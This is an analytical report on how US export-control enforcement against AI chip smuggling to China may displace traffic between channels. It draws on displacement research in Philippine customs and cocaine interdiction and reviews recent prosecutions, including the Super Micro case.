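# Export-control enforcement and the displacement of AI chip smuggling between air, sea and land

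## What is controlled, how AI chips travel, and what displacement means

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the processors used to train and run large AI models, known as AI accelerators or AI chips. Most of them come from the American firm Nvidia, whose A100 and H100 were the leading models in the first year of the controls. Smugglers get around the restrictions by buying chips in a third country and sending them on to China by air, sea or land. Customs officers and export investigators cannot open every box, so they concentrate on some airports, ports and companies. Smugglers may then give up, or they may move the goods another way, which is called displacement. The amount of displacement largely determines whether closer inspection of one channel keeps chips out of China or only changes how they get there.

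### The controls and why they follow the goods

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) placed new controls on advanced computing chips and on computers that contain them. Controlled goods carry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The number for these chips is 3A090, and 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain them, so a smuggler gains no legal advantage by building the chips into a server. The 4A090 classification took effect on 21 October 2022 and at first applied only to China, according to *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

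The original export controls covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. According to *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), these were a link to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second, and a computing speed that, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed, reached at least 4.8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Nvidia therefore slowed the link and legally sold the resulting A800 and H800 to Chinese customers.

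BIS closed that gap a year later. The revised rule dropped the link speed criterion and covered any chip that passed either the old performance threshold or a new one for performance density (computing power relative to the size of the chip), as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get the same computing power. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, also added ".z" paragraphs to nine other ECCNs, so that a product classified elsewhere on the control list faces the same restrictions if it meets the chip or computer criteria. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the latest rule, of November 2026, still defines the controlled hardware by ECCNs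 3A090 and 4A090 and the .z paragraphs.

In the year before the 2023 revision, BIS saw Chinese entities use third countries to divert restricted items or gain access to them, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The revision therefore extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, though with a presumption of approval for most of them. It also required a licence anywhere in the world for a buyer with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.

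Two weeks before BIS announced its 2023 list, Grunewald and Aird named ten places as the most likely staging posts: India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand, the UAE and Vietnam. The list covered only three of them. In the other seven, companies without a Chinese parent could still buy H100s without a licence, and in four of those seven they could do so until the rule of November 2026.

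The foreign direct product rule extends US law to sales between foreign companies. It covers goods made wholly abroad that never enter the United States, if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or of equipment designed in the United States. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains the rule plainly. US controls apply to export from the United States, re-export from one foreign country to another, and transfer within a country. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, quote the official formula that "the law follows the goods". For example, a reseller in Kuala Lumpur who ships a controlled server to Shenzhen without a licence breaks American law.

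Catching that reseller is harder. Nvidia sells partly to server builders such as Dell and Super Micro and partly through a few large distributors, who sell to a scattered network of small resellers. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a later resale only if they knew the buyer meant to divert the goods, though they are not allowed to ignore warning signs. BIS can fine a foreign firm on its own authority, but a criminal case requires an indictment and usually extradition.

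Since January 2026, whether a chip can legally be exported to China has depended partly on where it is shipped from. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips, under conditions that include laboratory testing in the United States before shipment. Re-exports of the same chips to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, so an application to ship an H200 from Thailand to Shanghai would almost certainly be refused.

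### Chips, servers and racks in transit

A loose accelerator weighs a few kilograms at most, but Grunewald and Aird expected smugglers to move mostly complete servers. Their reference case is Nvidia's DGX H100, which holds eight H100 chips and, by their figures, weighs 123 kg and takes up 0.114 cubic metres. At their price of about $35,000 a chip, the accelerators in one server are worth about $280,000, or more than $2,000 per kilogram of cargo. Current systems can be far heavier. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet that joins 72 accelerators, weighs more than a tonne, although its computing trays slide out and could be shipped separately.

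An aircraft loaded with AI servers reaches its weight limit before it runs out of room. IAPS calculates that an Airbus A380 could fit about 3,000 DGX H100 servers but can lift only about 550. The example only illustrates scale, since the A380 never entered service as a freighter. Those 550 servers would hold 4,400 chips, and six such loads would exceed the 25,000 chips a year that IAPS somewhat arbitrarily assumed would be enough to sustain one leading Chinese laboratory.

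The table compares the four ways of carrying the goods. The sea and air figures come from Grunewald and Aird, who call the assumptions behind their costs highly uncertain and mostly intuitive. They consider sea, land and air but not travellers carrying the goods in a suitcase, so that row is inferred from the goods' weight.

| Mode | Cost | Speed | Capacity | Exposure to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
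| Air freight | Assumed to be 2 to 20 times the sea rate for the same volume | Fastest over long distances | Hundreds of servers per large aircraft | Cargo manifest and customs declaration; low odds for any one box at a busy hub |
| Sea freight | About $500 for a 20-foot container, Singapore to Shanghai | Days to weeks | About 4,000 loose chips per container | One reported figure: 10% of containers, inspecting party unspecified |
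| Road | No estimate | Hanoi to Shenzhen in about 17 hours of driving | A truckload, including whole racks | Border checkpoints; more theft and damage on the way |
| Hand carriage | A passenger fare | As fast as the traveller | A few loose chips, no servers | Baggage screening and passenger customs |

Freight is a trivial part of the cost of smuggling chips. For smugglers who buy loose chips through shell companies, the IAPS study estimates shipping costs of about 20 cents a chip, out of a total smuggling cost of about $4,700 a chip that consists almost entirely of wages, offices and fees. The air component looks too low for servers, because airlines charge for dense cargo by the kilogram and the study scales its rate by volume. But even at an assumed five dollars a kilogram, flying a DGX H100 would cost about $615, or $77 a chip, which is roughly 0.2% of the chip's price. Switching between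 air and sea therefore makes little difference to a smuggler's costs. The choice should depend on delay, damage and, above all, the chance of getting caught, and later work on other contraband formally models how smugglers choose a channel given that trade-off.

The study offers more reasoning than numbers on the chance that a smuggled shipment is detected. Its authors think smugglers generally prefer ordinary commercial carriers, because these are cheap and reliable, and avoid customs altogether only as a last resort. About a third of the cocaine smuggled out of South America travels on commercial ships, and a smuggled server is harder to detect than cocaine because it has no telltale smell and looks like any other server to most inspectors. Any one consignment is also less likely to be searched at a large port or cargo airport, and the suspected transit countries have several of the largest.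 Singapore's container port ranked second in the world, and Taiwan's main air hub handled about 2.5 million tonnes of cargo in 2022. Goods that only change carriers in a third country often wait in a bonded warehouse, which customs law treats as outside that country, so they may never clear customs there.

An export-enforcement expert told Grunewald and Aird that smugglers would probably use airline cargo services because they are faster and more convenient than the alternatives. In their prediction most relevant to displacement, Grunewald and Aird expected smugglers to switch to sea freight if air shipments began to seem more likely to be inspected, or if the servers were too heavy to fly, and to switch to land if that seemed least likely to lead to detection. They did not examine rail in detail, but guessed that it would be a better option than road.

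The prediction is sensible, but it rests on interviews, reading about other smuggling cases and reasoning from first principles. The paper uses no shipment data and describes its conclusions as based "partly on abstract reasoning and conjecture". No published study appears to have tested the prediction since. The paper's assumption about how chips travel now is also less certain than the main text suggests. Its cost appendix puts the probability of air shipment at 80% for loose chips but only 50% for the scenario in which smugglers buy mainly servers, and the paper predicts that most smugglers would move servers. If half the servers already go by sea, a crackdown at airports would displace less traffic, and the smugglers it did displace could use a sea channel that already works.

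### Displacement and how to count it

A channel is one combination of transport mode, route and declared paperwork. For example, a server flown from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong as "consumer graphics cards" would be using a different channel if it went by ship, passed through Bangkok or was declared as used office equipment. Displacement is the movement of illegal traffic to another channel because the authorities police the first more closely. The displacement ratio is the rise in illegal traffic on other channels divided by the fall on the policed one.

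Suppose that inspectors begin opening air cargo and that smuggling by air drops by 100 chips a month.

- Full displacement: smuggling by sea and land rises by 100 chips, the ratio is 1, and China receives as many chips as before.
- Partial displacement: the other channels gain 40 chips, the ratio is 0.4, and 60 chips a month stop.
- More than full displacement: the other channels gain 120 chips, the ratio is 1.2, and the crackdown has left the problem larger.

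The last case can happen if smugglers who are forced to look for a new route find one that is better than their old one. The ratio can also fall below zero when nervous smugglers cut back on channels that nobody was policing, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

Measuring displacement requires knowing what would have happened without the crackdown. Demand for AI chips has grown quickly, so smuggling by sea might have risen anyway. If 50 of the 120 extra chips would have come by sea regardless, the true ratio is 0.7 and the inspections reduced smuggling overall. The unit also matters because newer chips do the work of several older ones, so the number or weight of boxes can fall while the computing power in them rises. Analysts therefore often convert shipments into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing power.

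Traffic can shift in four ways, each of which leaves different traces. A change of transport mode, such as the move from air to sea that IAPS predicted, replaces the air waybill with a bill of lading in carriers' documents. A change of route uses the same mode but passes through another country. BIS was reacting to route changes when it widened its country list in 2023, and the wider list gave smugglers a reason to favour the countries still off it.

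Smugglers can change the paperwork without changing the physical route. They can relabel data-centre chips as consumer ones, or split a large order among several shell companies so that no distributor sees a suspicious quantity. Grunewald and Aird thought smugglers could plausibly replace a whole purchasing scheme with a similarly effective one after enforcement shut it down. By their cost figures, this costs more than switching carriers, because new companies need staff and offices while a new carrier needs only a booking. In practice the kinds of displacement overlap, because a consignment that moves from an airport to a seaport usually gets new documents and often a new transit country.

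The fourth possibility involves no shipment to China, because a Chinese company can rent computing time on chips in a data centre abroad and use them over the internet. Grunewald and Aird left this out of their study because in 2023 it was legal for a Chinese firm even to own such a data centre. The October 2023 rule then restricted purchases by Chinese-owned companies abroad, but renting still appeared lawful. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then climbed into the top ranks of AI chip importers as data centres there served customers in China. BIS did not act against large-scale renting until the rule of November 2026.

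Counting only chips can hide a shift to rented computing. If tighter inspection leads a Chinese laboratory to replace smuggled servers with rented ones in Malaysia, smuggling into China falls and no other smuggling channel grows, so the displacement ratio for chips is zero. Yet the laboratory has the same computing power as before. Malaysian import figures do not show where the servers end up, because they rise in the same way whether the servers stay in a local data centre or are re-exported to China. National Law Review assumes that some stayed and some went on to China.

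## Displacement measured in Philippine customs and cocaine interdiction

Researchers have looked for displacement in ordinary imports into the Philippines and in cocaine bound for the United States, two trades with a longer record than AI chips. The Philippine study comes closest to measuring displacement, because the inspections covered goods from only some countries. Most of the cocaine research relies on simulations, which can show how displacement might work but are much weaker evidence of how much of it happens. Research on both trades builds on the same simple account of how a smuggler picks a channel.

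### How a smuggler chooses a channel

Suppose a smuggler can send a shipment worth v dollars through several channels. On channel i, freight and delay cost him cᵢ, and customs seizes the goods with probability pᵢ. His expected cost is cᵢ + pᵢ × v, and he picks the channel where it is lowest.

Suppose a smuggler wants to move servers worth $500,000. (The figures are made up and do not estimate real seizure rates.) Air freight and delay cost $5,000 and customs seizes 2% of air shipments, so the expected cost is $5,000 + $10,000 = $15,000. Sea freight and delay cost $22,000, mostly because the servers sit idle for weeks, and customs seizes 1% of sea shipments, so the expected cost is $22,000 + $5,000 = $27,000, and the smuggler chooses air.

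Customs officers then start opening air cargo, and the seizure rate there rises to 10%. Sending the servers by air now costs $55,000, which is $40,000 more than before. The smuggler can switch to sea for $27,000, so the crackdown costs him only $12,000 a shipment, or 2.4% of what the goods are worth. He switches once the seizure rate for air passes 4.4%, and any inspections beyond that point add nothing to his costs. If customs also raised the seizure rate at sea to 10%, sea would cost $72,000, so he would go back to air and bear the full $40,000 increase. A 6.6% seizure rate at sea would be enough to impose that increase, because sea would then cost as much as air.

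The cost of the next-best channel therefore limits what a crackdown can achieve. Whether traffic falls at all depends on the smuggler's profit. A smuggler who earns $20,000 a shipment before these costs will quit when the cheapest channel costs $27,000, while one who earns $100,000 will switch to sea. If 30 of every 100 air shipments belong to smugglers who quit, the other 70 move to sea and the displacement ratio is 0.7.

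Switching also has a one-time cost. To use the sea channel, the smuggler may need a new freight forwarder, another shell company or a contact at the port. Suppose these cost $280,000 in total, and that once the crackdown is in place, each shipment costs him $28,000 less by sea than by air. He recovers the setup cost after ten shipments. A smuggler planning fifty shipments will therefore switch, while one planning three will either keep using air and accept the risk, or stop. Displacement should then be greatest among the largest operations, which are also the ones customs would most like to stop.

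### The Philippine customs reform

*Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Dean Yang, 2008) provides the best test of this reasoning, using a change in Philippine customs rules. The Philippine government had hired private firms to inspect imports before they left the country of origin. The inspectors checked the value and tariff class of each shipment, which made it harder for importers, and any customs officers they had bribed, to understate the duty. Between November 1989 and February 1992, only goods from nine places required inspection: Brunei, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand.

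The programme exempted shipments with a declared value below $5,000. Importers exploited this by splitting large consignments into small batches, or by understating the value of a single shipment slightly above the threshold. To close the loophole, the government cut the threshold twice without warning, to $2,500 on 2 May 1990 and to $500 on 1 November.

Yang obtained records of every shipment that passed through formal customs and compared imports from the nine inspected places with imports from the rest of the world, before and after the change. Anything that affected all imports, such as higher penalties or better pay for customs officers, would affect both groups and cancel out in the comparison. He also checked the eighteen months before April 1990 and found no sign that the two groups were already diverging.

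Importers first responded by using the same method at a lower value. After the May change, the share of goods from the nine places with declared values between $500 and $2,500 rose sharply. It fell just as sharply in November, when the government closed that range too. Imports from other countries showed neither change, so the pattern is hard to explain except as evasion.

After November, importers had two visible ways to avoid inspection. They could declare shipments below $500, which meant sending a great many small parcels. Or they could send the goods to an export processing zone, where licensed manufacturers could import materials without duty or preshipment inspection. Goods sent there were supposed to go into products for export, but people in the Philippines told Yang that some ended up on the domestic market. The table gives the share of import value in each category.

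| Type of shipment | Nine inspected places, before | Nine inspected places, after | Other countries, before | Other countries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared at $500 to $5,000 | 5.07% | 3.67% | 1.89% | 1.92% |
| Declared below $500 | 0.25% | 0.30% | 0.11% | 0.14% |
| Sent to export processing zones | 4.89% | 9.09% | 5.24% | 5.73% |

In Yang's regressions, the targeted category's share of imports from the nine places fell by 1.7 percentage points, while the zones' share rose by 2.7 points. Shipments below $500 barely changed. Dividing the rise by the drop gives a displacement ratio of about 1.6, which would mean that the reform increased total evasion.

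Yang concludes only that he cannot reject the hypothesis that total duty avoidance stayed the same. He estimates that the three categories together rose by 1.0 percentage point, with a standard error of 1.3, which gives a 95% range from a drop of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 3.5. A drop of 1.5 points would mean the reform stopped nearly all the evasion it targeted. The rise in zone shipments is statistically significant by itself, so some displacement almost certainly occurred, but the amount is far less certain than the paper's title suggests.

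The ratio could also be wrong in ways that no standard error captures. Yang could observe only two alternatives, so he missed any importers who switched to outright smuggling or another kind of fraud, which would make his figure too low. But some of the firms that moved may have started obeying the law. An exporter who had been splitting shipments to avoid duty on raw materials could move to a zone and legally import the same materials duty-free. The customs data cannot distinguish that firm from one that used the zone to keep evading duty.

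#### Why larger and higher-tariff flows moved more

Splitting shipments takes less preparation than using a zone, but every batch adds packaging, paperwork and the chance that an officer notices forty identical parcels. To use a zone, the importer must first set up a licensed firm there or find one willing to help. After that, customs officers have little reason to look at the goods.

In Yang's model, an importer with a total duty bill of T smuggles a fraction γ of his goods and gains Tγ − kγ² − F. Here F is the fixed cost of the smuggling method, and k measures how steeply its running costs rise as he smuggles more. The most profitable fraction is T/(2k), which gives a net gain of T²/(4k) − F.

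A hypothetical example shows how a crackdown can increase evasion. An importer owes $100,000 in duty. Splitting shipments has no fixed cost and a k of $100,000, so he smuggles half his goods and gains $25,000. The zone has a fixed cost of $20,000 and a k of $60,000. He would smuggle 83% of his goods there but gain only $21,700, so he sticks with splitting. The government then doubles the k for splitting, which cuts the gain from that method to $12,500. He moves to the zone, and the smuggled share of his goods rises from 50% to 83%. The crackdown lowers his gain from $25,000 to $21,700 but increases the duty he evades. More than full displacement can therefore occur even when the smuggler already knew about the other route and had avoided it because of its fixed cost.

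*Theory Appendix for "Can Enforcement Backfire?"* (Yang, 2006) drops several of the simplifications by letting prices and each firm's import volume adjust. An importer who stays with the targeted method always smuggles a smaller share than before, but one who switches may smuggle a larger or smaller share, so the direction cannot be predicted from theory alone.

In the model, if the new method has higher fixed costs and lower running costs, an importer gains by switching only when the duty bill T exceeds 2√(k₁k₂(F₂ − F₁)/(k₁ − k₂)), or about $83,000 with the illustrative numbers. An importer who owes less than that will stay with splitting and smuggle less. Since the duty bill is the tariff rate multiplied by the volume of imports, displacement should be greatest for products with high tariffs and large volumes.

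Goods with higher tariffs shifted more. For a product group with roughly average volume, such as paper and pulp, a tariff 10 percentage points higher was associated with an extra 1.6 points of imports leaving the targeted category and the same increase in imports entering the zones. The tariff mattered less where volumes were already large, which is expected if most of those importers had already passed the threshold. The test is indirect because Yang had volumes for 21 broad product groups, not for individual importers. But it counts against two innocent explanations, that importers disliked waiting for an inspector and that Asian manufacturers happened to be opening factories in the zones, because neither group would have had a reason to move high-tariff goods in particular.

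Yang estimates that the reform cost the Philippine government $36.8 million over fifteen months. The government collected about $21.9 million more in duty on small shipments and saved $2.7 million in inspection fees on goods that moved elsewhere, but it paid $28.0 million for new inspections and lost $33.3 million in duty on goods that moved to the zones. Displacement caused only part of the loss. The inspection firms charged at least $225 a shipment, even for one worth $600, so the new fees would have exceeded the extra duty by about $6 million even if nobody had moved to the zones.

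This displacement did not involve a change of transport mode. A carton from Osaka could arrive in Manila on the same ship before and after the reform, with a different value or destination on its papers. Yang mentions a change of mode only in a footnote on drugs, which says that more frequent searches of air passengers discouraged smuggling by individual travellers and that shipping containers offered an alternative. Travellers are cheap to recruit but carry little, while containers take more organisation and hold far more. Split shipments and the zones presented the same trade-off, though Yang does not measure it for drugs.

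### Cocaine interdiction and the price gap

Cocaine smugglers do change transport modes, but there are no customs records of what they carried. In 1986 the US Defense Department asked the research organisation RAND whether greater military involvement in interdiction, the seizure of drugs on their way into the country, would reduce drug use. Congress was then considering a bill to put the armed forces in charge of interdiction. *Sealing the Borders* (Reuter, Crawford and Cave, 1988) concluded that greater military involvement would do little to reduce cocaine use, mainly because smuggling costs made up only a small share of the drug's final price. Smugglers' ability to adapt would weaken the effect further.

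Agencies usually judged interdiction by how much they seized, but that figure can mislead in either direction. If patrols become so effective that smugglers abandon a route, seizures there drop to zero. Marijuana seizures fell from about 4,000 tonnes in 1981 to 2,000 in 1985, but Reuter and colleagues thought interdiction may have been working better by then, because Mexican and American growers seemed to have replaced smugglers of Colombian marijuana. Over the same years, cocaine seizures rose from under 2 tonnes to more than 25, yet cocaine became cheaper.

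Reuter and colleagues therefore proposed a test based on the price gap, which is the difference between what a drug costs in the exporting country and what it sells for on arrival. In a competitive market, the gap should equal the total cost of transport, lost cargo, bribes and the wages that pilots and crews demand for risking prison. If a crackdown pushes smugglers onto a route that is nearly as cheap, the gap hardly widens, however much of the drug police seize. In the server example, it would widen by $12,000 rather than $40,000.

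The Drug Enforcement Administration's figures imply that the gap for cocaine narrowed from $40,900 a kilogram in 1983 to $28,000 in 1986, although federal spending on interdiction had more than doubled since 1981. The gap for marijuana widened from about $460 to $692 a kilogram, but the drug had also become stronger, so buyers may just have been paying for quality.

The price gap also has weaknesses, several of which Reuter and colleagues acknowledge. Their arrival prices came from large deals inside the United States, in some cases after the drugs had changed hands at least once. The gap can also narrow because smugglers become more experienced, and interdiction might then be keeping prices higher than they would otherwise have been, even as they fall. A falling gap therefore does not prove that enforcement has no effect, but it makes it very hard to claim that rising seizures show success.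 The equivalent for AI chips is the premium that Chinese buyers pay over the legal price abroad.

#### A simulation with eleven routes

To study how smugglers adapt, Reuter and colleagues built a simulation called SOAR. In the cocaine version, smugglers choose among five air routes, five sea routes and one land route. At the start, customs and the coast guard intercept 20% of air shipments, 23% of sea shipments and 10% of land shipments. The land route is the safest but expensive, because couriers carry the drug across the Mexican border in loads of at most 50 kilograms. Smugglers watch which shipments get through, give more weight to recent experience, and more often use the routes that seem safe.

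The researchers then raised the interception rate to 50% on some of the air and sea routes. In some runs the riskier routes stayed the same. In others they changed unpredictably, so a smuggler could not rely on past experience to avoid them.

| Routes with 50% interception | Change in smugglers' costs | Cocaine seized | Share of deliveries by land |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 32.5 tonnes | 8% |
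| Two, fixed | +2% | 34.7 tonnes | 9% |
| Two, changing at random | +12% | 41.5 tonnes | 12% |
| Five, changing at random | +38% | 58.3 tonnes | 19% |
| All ten air and sea routes | +70% | 78.2 tonnes | 28% |

With five risky routes, seizures rise by 79% and smugglers' costs rise by about half as much. Even when all ten routes are risky, the extra cost is only about $8,000 a kilogram, for a drug that sold for about $250,000 a kilogram on the street. When Reuter and colleagues let higher prices reduce demand, consumption falls by 15% with five risky routes and by 25% with ten.

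The results fit the simple cost model with two additions, one of which is crowding. Most of the cocaine keeps moving by air and sea even when the land route is five times safer, because the simulation raises the cost of each route as more traffic uses it. If the next-best channel has little capacity, less smuggling will therefore shift to it than the cost of a single shipment would suggest.

Policing two routes also costs smugglers about five times as much when they do not know which two, because they can only move to the cheaper channel if they know which one it is. Reuter and colleagues do not recommend constant reshuffling, since moving ships and aircraft costs money and agencies would have to hide the moves. Still, the effect of surprise may be the study's most useful finding for anyone with too few inspectors.

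SOAR cannot measure how much cocaine is displaced, because its main runs require smugglers to deliver the same quantity whatever happens. The simulation assumes full displacement and calculates what it costs. Many of the inputs are informed guesses. Reuter and colleagues generally chose the assumption more favourable to interdiction where they had no data, which makes the poor results for cocaine more convincing. But they warn that the simulation may overstate how quickly smugglers adjust, which would make interdiction look worse than it is.

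The same model, with the same freedom to change routes, produced an effect more than twice as large for marijuana as for cocaine. With all ten routes at the higher rate, marijuana smuggling costs rose by 166% and imports fell by 60%. Enforcement can still reduce smuggling when smugglers adapt, but the result depends a good deal on what the goods cost and how they travel.

### The balloon effect and its critics

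People who study drug policy often call this kind of displacement the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another. Since the amount of air inside a balloon stays the same, the image presupposes a displacement ratio of 1.

The most ambitious attempt to reproduce the effect is a simulation called NarcoLogic. *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* (Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues, 2019) uses it to represent cocaine moving through Central America from the early 2000s to 2014. In the model, two competing trafficking organisations decide which transit points to use. Local groups at each point buy cocaine and pass it on to the next, weighing profit against the risk of a seizure. A single interdiction force chooses which stretches of the network to patrol each month and returns to places where it has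 made large seizures.

A trafficking organisation opens new transit points when its losses exceed what it will tolerate. When losses are low, it closes the riskiest ones to save the cut that each extra middleman takes. Early shipments go straight to Guatemala and Honduras, where profits are highest. Seizures on these long routes then push traffickers towards shorter hops that start further south.

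Magliocca and colleagues compared the simulation's results with a US government database of known cocaine movements. The simulation reproduced the southward shift and matched the timing of flows reasonably well in several areas, but did poorly in Petén in northern Guatemala. A version without central coordination by the trafficking organisations did worse almost everywhere. In that version, cocaine mostly failed to reach remote areas because no local group could see the risks across the whole network.

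Magliocca and colleagues then varied how many stretches the interdiction force could patrol. More patrols meant more cocaine seized, but beyond the baseline of 125 stretches a month the total value of the seizures did not rise significantly. The number of active transit points did not fall either. They conclude that cocaine trafficking is as widespread and hard to eradicate as it is "because of interdiction".

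That claim is stronger than the simulation supports. The simulated traffickers were programmed to open new sites after heavy losses, so the simulation shows that this rule can produce a pattern like the real one, but other rules might do so too. The two versions tested against the data differ in whether traffickers coordinate. Both include an interdiction force, so comparing them reveals little about where cocaine would have gone without one. The total amount entering Central America is also an input taken from the government database, so the simulation cannot show whether interdiction reduced the overall flow. The database records only the shipments that authorities know about, so some of the apparent movement could reflect where they were looking.

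Peter Reuter, the RAND study's lead author, later cautioned in *The Mobility of Drug Trafficking* (2014) against assuming that a crackdown caused every shift in drug routes that followed it. Routes can also move because a trafficking group breaks up, a government loses control of a region or demand grows somewhere new. The Philippine study had unaffected countries as a comparison group to rule out such explanations, but cocaine researchers seldom have anything similar.

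In *Popping the Balloon Effect* (2012), the criminologists James Windle and Graham Farrell argue that displacement is often only partial, so enforcement can reduce total traffic even when some of it moves elsewhere. Yang acknowledges that most earlier research on crime supports this view. When American states raised the drinking age, for instance, researchers found only a small shift from alcohol to marijuana.

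The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because displacement depends on the offenders and their alternatives. An importer with a large duty bill and access to a duty-free zone has a strong reason to switch methods, whereas a teenager who cannot buy beer has no business to protect and may well do something else that evening. Yang expects displacement to be large when enforcement targets one method and leaves a profitable alternative open, and when the offenders are organised groups that can afford to set it up. Where those conditions are missing, Windle and Farrell's caution is the better default. For organised smuggling of valuable goods, nearly full displacement seems more plausible to me than crime research in general would suggest, but there is little evidence for it.

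### What carries over to chips

Like the Philippine imports and unlike cocaine, AI chips are legal goods that usually pass through formal customs, and the offence lies in the destination, the buyer or the description on the papers. A server can therefore travel on an ordinary cargo flight without the pilot's knowledge. Cocaine smugglers often need their own aircraft and a crew willing to risk prison. In NarcoLogic, moving cocaine therefore costs $3,486 a kilogram by air, against $160 by sea and $371 by land. Freight is a trivial cost for chips, so chip smugglers should find it easier to change modes than cocaine smugglers do.

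The high value of AI servers also makes displacement more likely. A smuggling operation that handles dozens of servers can easily pay for a new shell company or forwarder. Demand for large clusters also comes from relatively few buyers. An intermediary with one big customer in China can spread the cost of a new channel over hundreds of servers, and Yang's results suggest that such a flow would be among the first to move. But investigators who identify one large buyer or intermediary can disrupt much more of the chip trade than they could of the drug trade by arresting a single courier.

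The economics of seizure, however, favour enforcement far more for chips than for cocaine. If inspectors seize one shipment in five, a cocaine smuggler must buy 1.25 kilograms for every kilogram that arrives. At RAND's assumed export price of $7,500 per kilogram, this adds $1,875, less than 1% of the $250,000 retail price. With the same losses, a smuggler who pays $35,000 for an H100 must spend an extra $8,750 for each one delivered, or a quarter of the purchase price. RAND was pessimistic about cocaine largely because smuggling accounted for only about 10% of the final price, and that reason does not apply to chips. However, nobody has shown that inspectors find anything like one smuggled server in five.

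Lost chips are also harder to replace than lost cocaine. Farmers can plant more coca, but only a few companies design and make leading AI chips, and a smuggler who loses a shipment must find another willing seller. Chips and servers also carry serial numbers, so investigators who recover one in China may be able to trace it to the original buyer. In the cost model, tracing and checks on buyers raise p on every channel at once, whether air, sea or road, which is how customs got the full $40,000 in the example.

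Finally, servers are bulky. In RAND's simulation, cocaine smugglers could fall back on couriers carrying up to 50 kilograms on their backs. A 123-kilogram server cannot be divided into loads of that size without taking it apart. Smugglers can carry loose chips in a suitcase, but the buyer then needs compatible boards, cooling and networking. If inspectors covered both air and sea cargo well, smugglers of complete servers would have fewer alternative routes than cocaine smugglers did, and the road routes into China would matter most.

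## Shipments out of the United States in five prosecutions

Since August 2025, federal prosecutors have announced at least five cases describing how AI chips left the United States on their way to China. The defendants are 13 people and one company. Prosecutors obtained messages, bank records and security-camera footage, so these cases are also the best public evidence of how smugglers react when somebody checks on them.

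The Justice Department's announcements and the press coverage of the five prosecutions do not say how the goods were transported. Prosecutors need to show that the defendants knowingly sent controlled goods to China without a licence, or lied about them, and whether the goods went by plane or ship makes no legal difference. The full court files may well record the transport mode, so a blank in the table does not mean that investigators did not know it. The table lists allegations, except for what some defendants have admitted in guilty pleas.

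| | Super Micro | Operation Gatekeeper | Janford Realtor | ALX Solutions | Earthmade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court and announcement | New York, March 2026 | Houston, December 2025 | Tampa, November 2025 | Los Angeles, August 2025 | Los Angeles, October 2026 |
| Alleged conduct | From about October 2023; orders in 2024 and 2025 | October 2024 to May 2025 (Hsu); from November 2023 (Gong and Yuan) | From 2023 | October 2022 to July 2025 | 2023 to 2024 |
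| Hardware | Servers with H100, H200 and B200 chips | H100 and H200 chips | Hundreds of Nvidia chips and ten HP supercomputers | AI chips, model not named | Servers with A100 and H100 chips |
| Value | $2.5 billion ordered; at least $510 million allegedly diverted | At least $160 million, including attempts | Not stated | Tens of millions of dollars | More than $300 million |
| Declared destination | A company in Southeast Asia | US buyers, or countries that needed no licence (Gong) | Not stated | Singapore and Malaysia | Malaysia and Singapore |
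| Transit countries | Taiwan, then Southeast Asia | Singapore and Malaysia | Not stated | Singapore and Malaysia | Malaysia and Singapore |
| **Transport mode** | **Blank: not stated** | **Blank: not stated** | **Blank: not stated** | **Blank: not stated** | **Blank: not stated** |
| Detection | Trigger not stated; evidence includes camera footage and messages | Trigger not stated; agents stopped one shipment and watched a warehouse | Not stated | Trigger not stated; evidence includes export records, payments and phones | Trigger not stated; evidence includes bank records and emails |
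| Status | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty | Charges against four people; one arrest by late November 2025 | Probably one prison sentence, of a year and a day | Arrest of the owner on 1 October 2026 |

### Super Micro and its Southeast Asian customer

The largest case concerns servers that Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, builds around Nvidia chips. In the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors accuse three men of diverting the servers to China. Wally Liaw co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board, Steven Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The company is not a defendant. In August 2026, after an independent review, it said its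 current senior managers had not known about the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two men told executives at a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* identifies the buyer as a Thai company and the final customer as Alibaba, which denies receiving the hardware.

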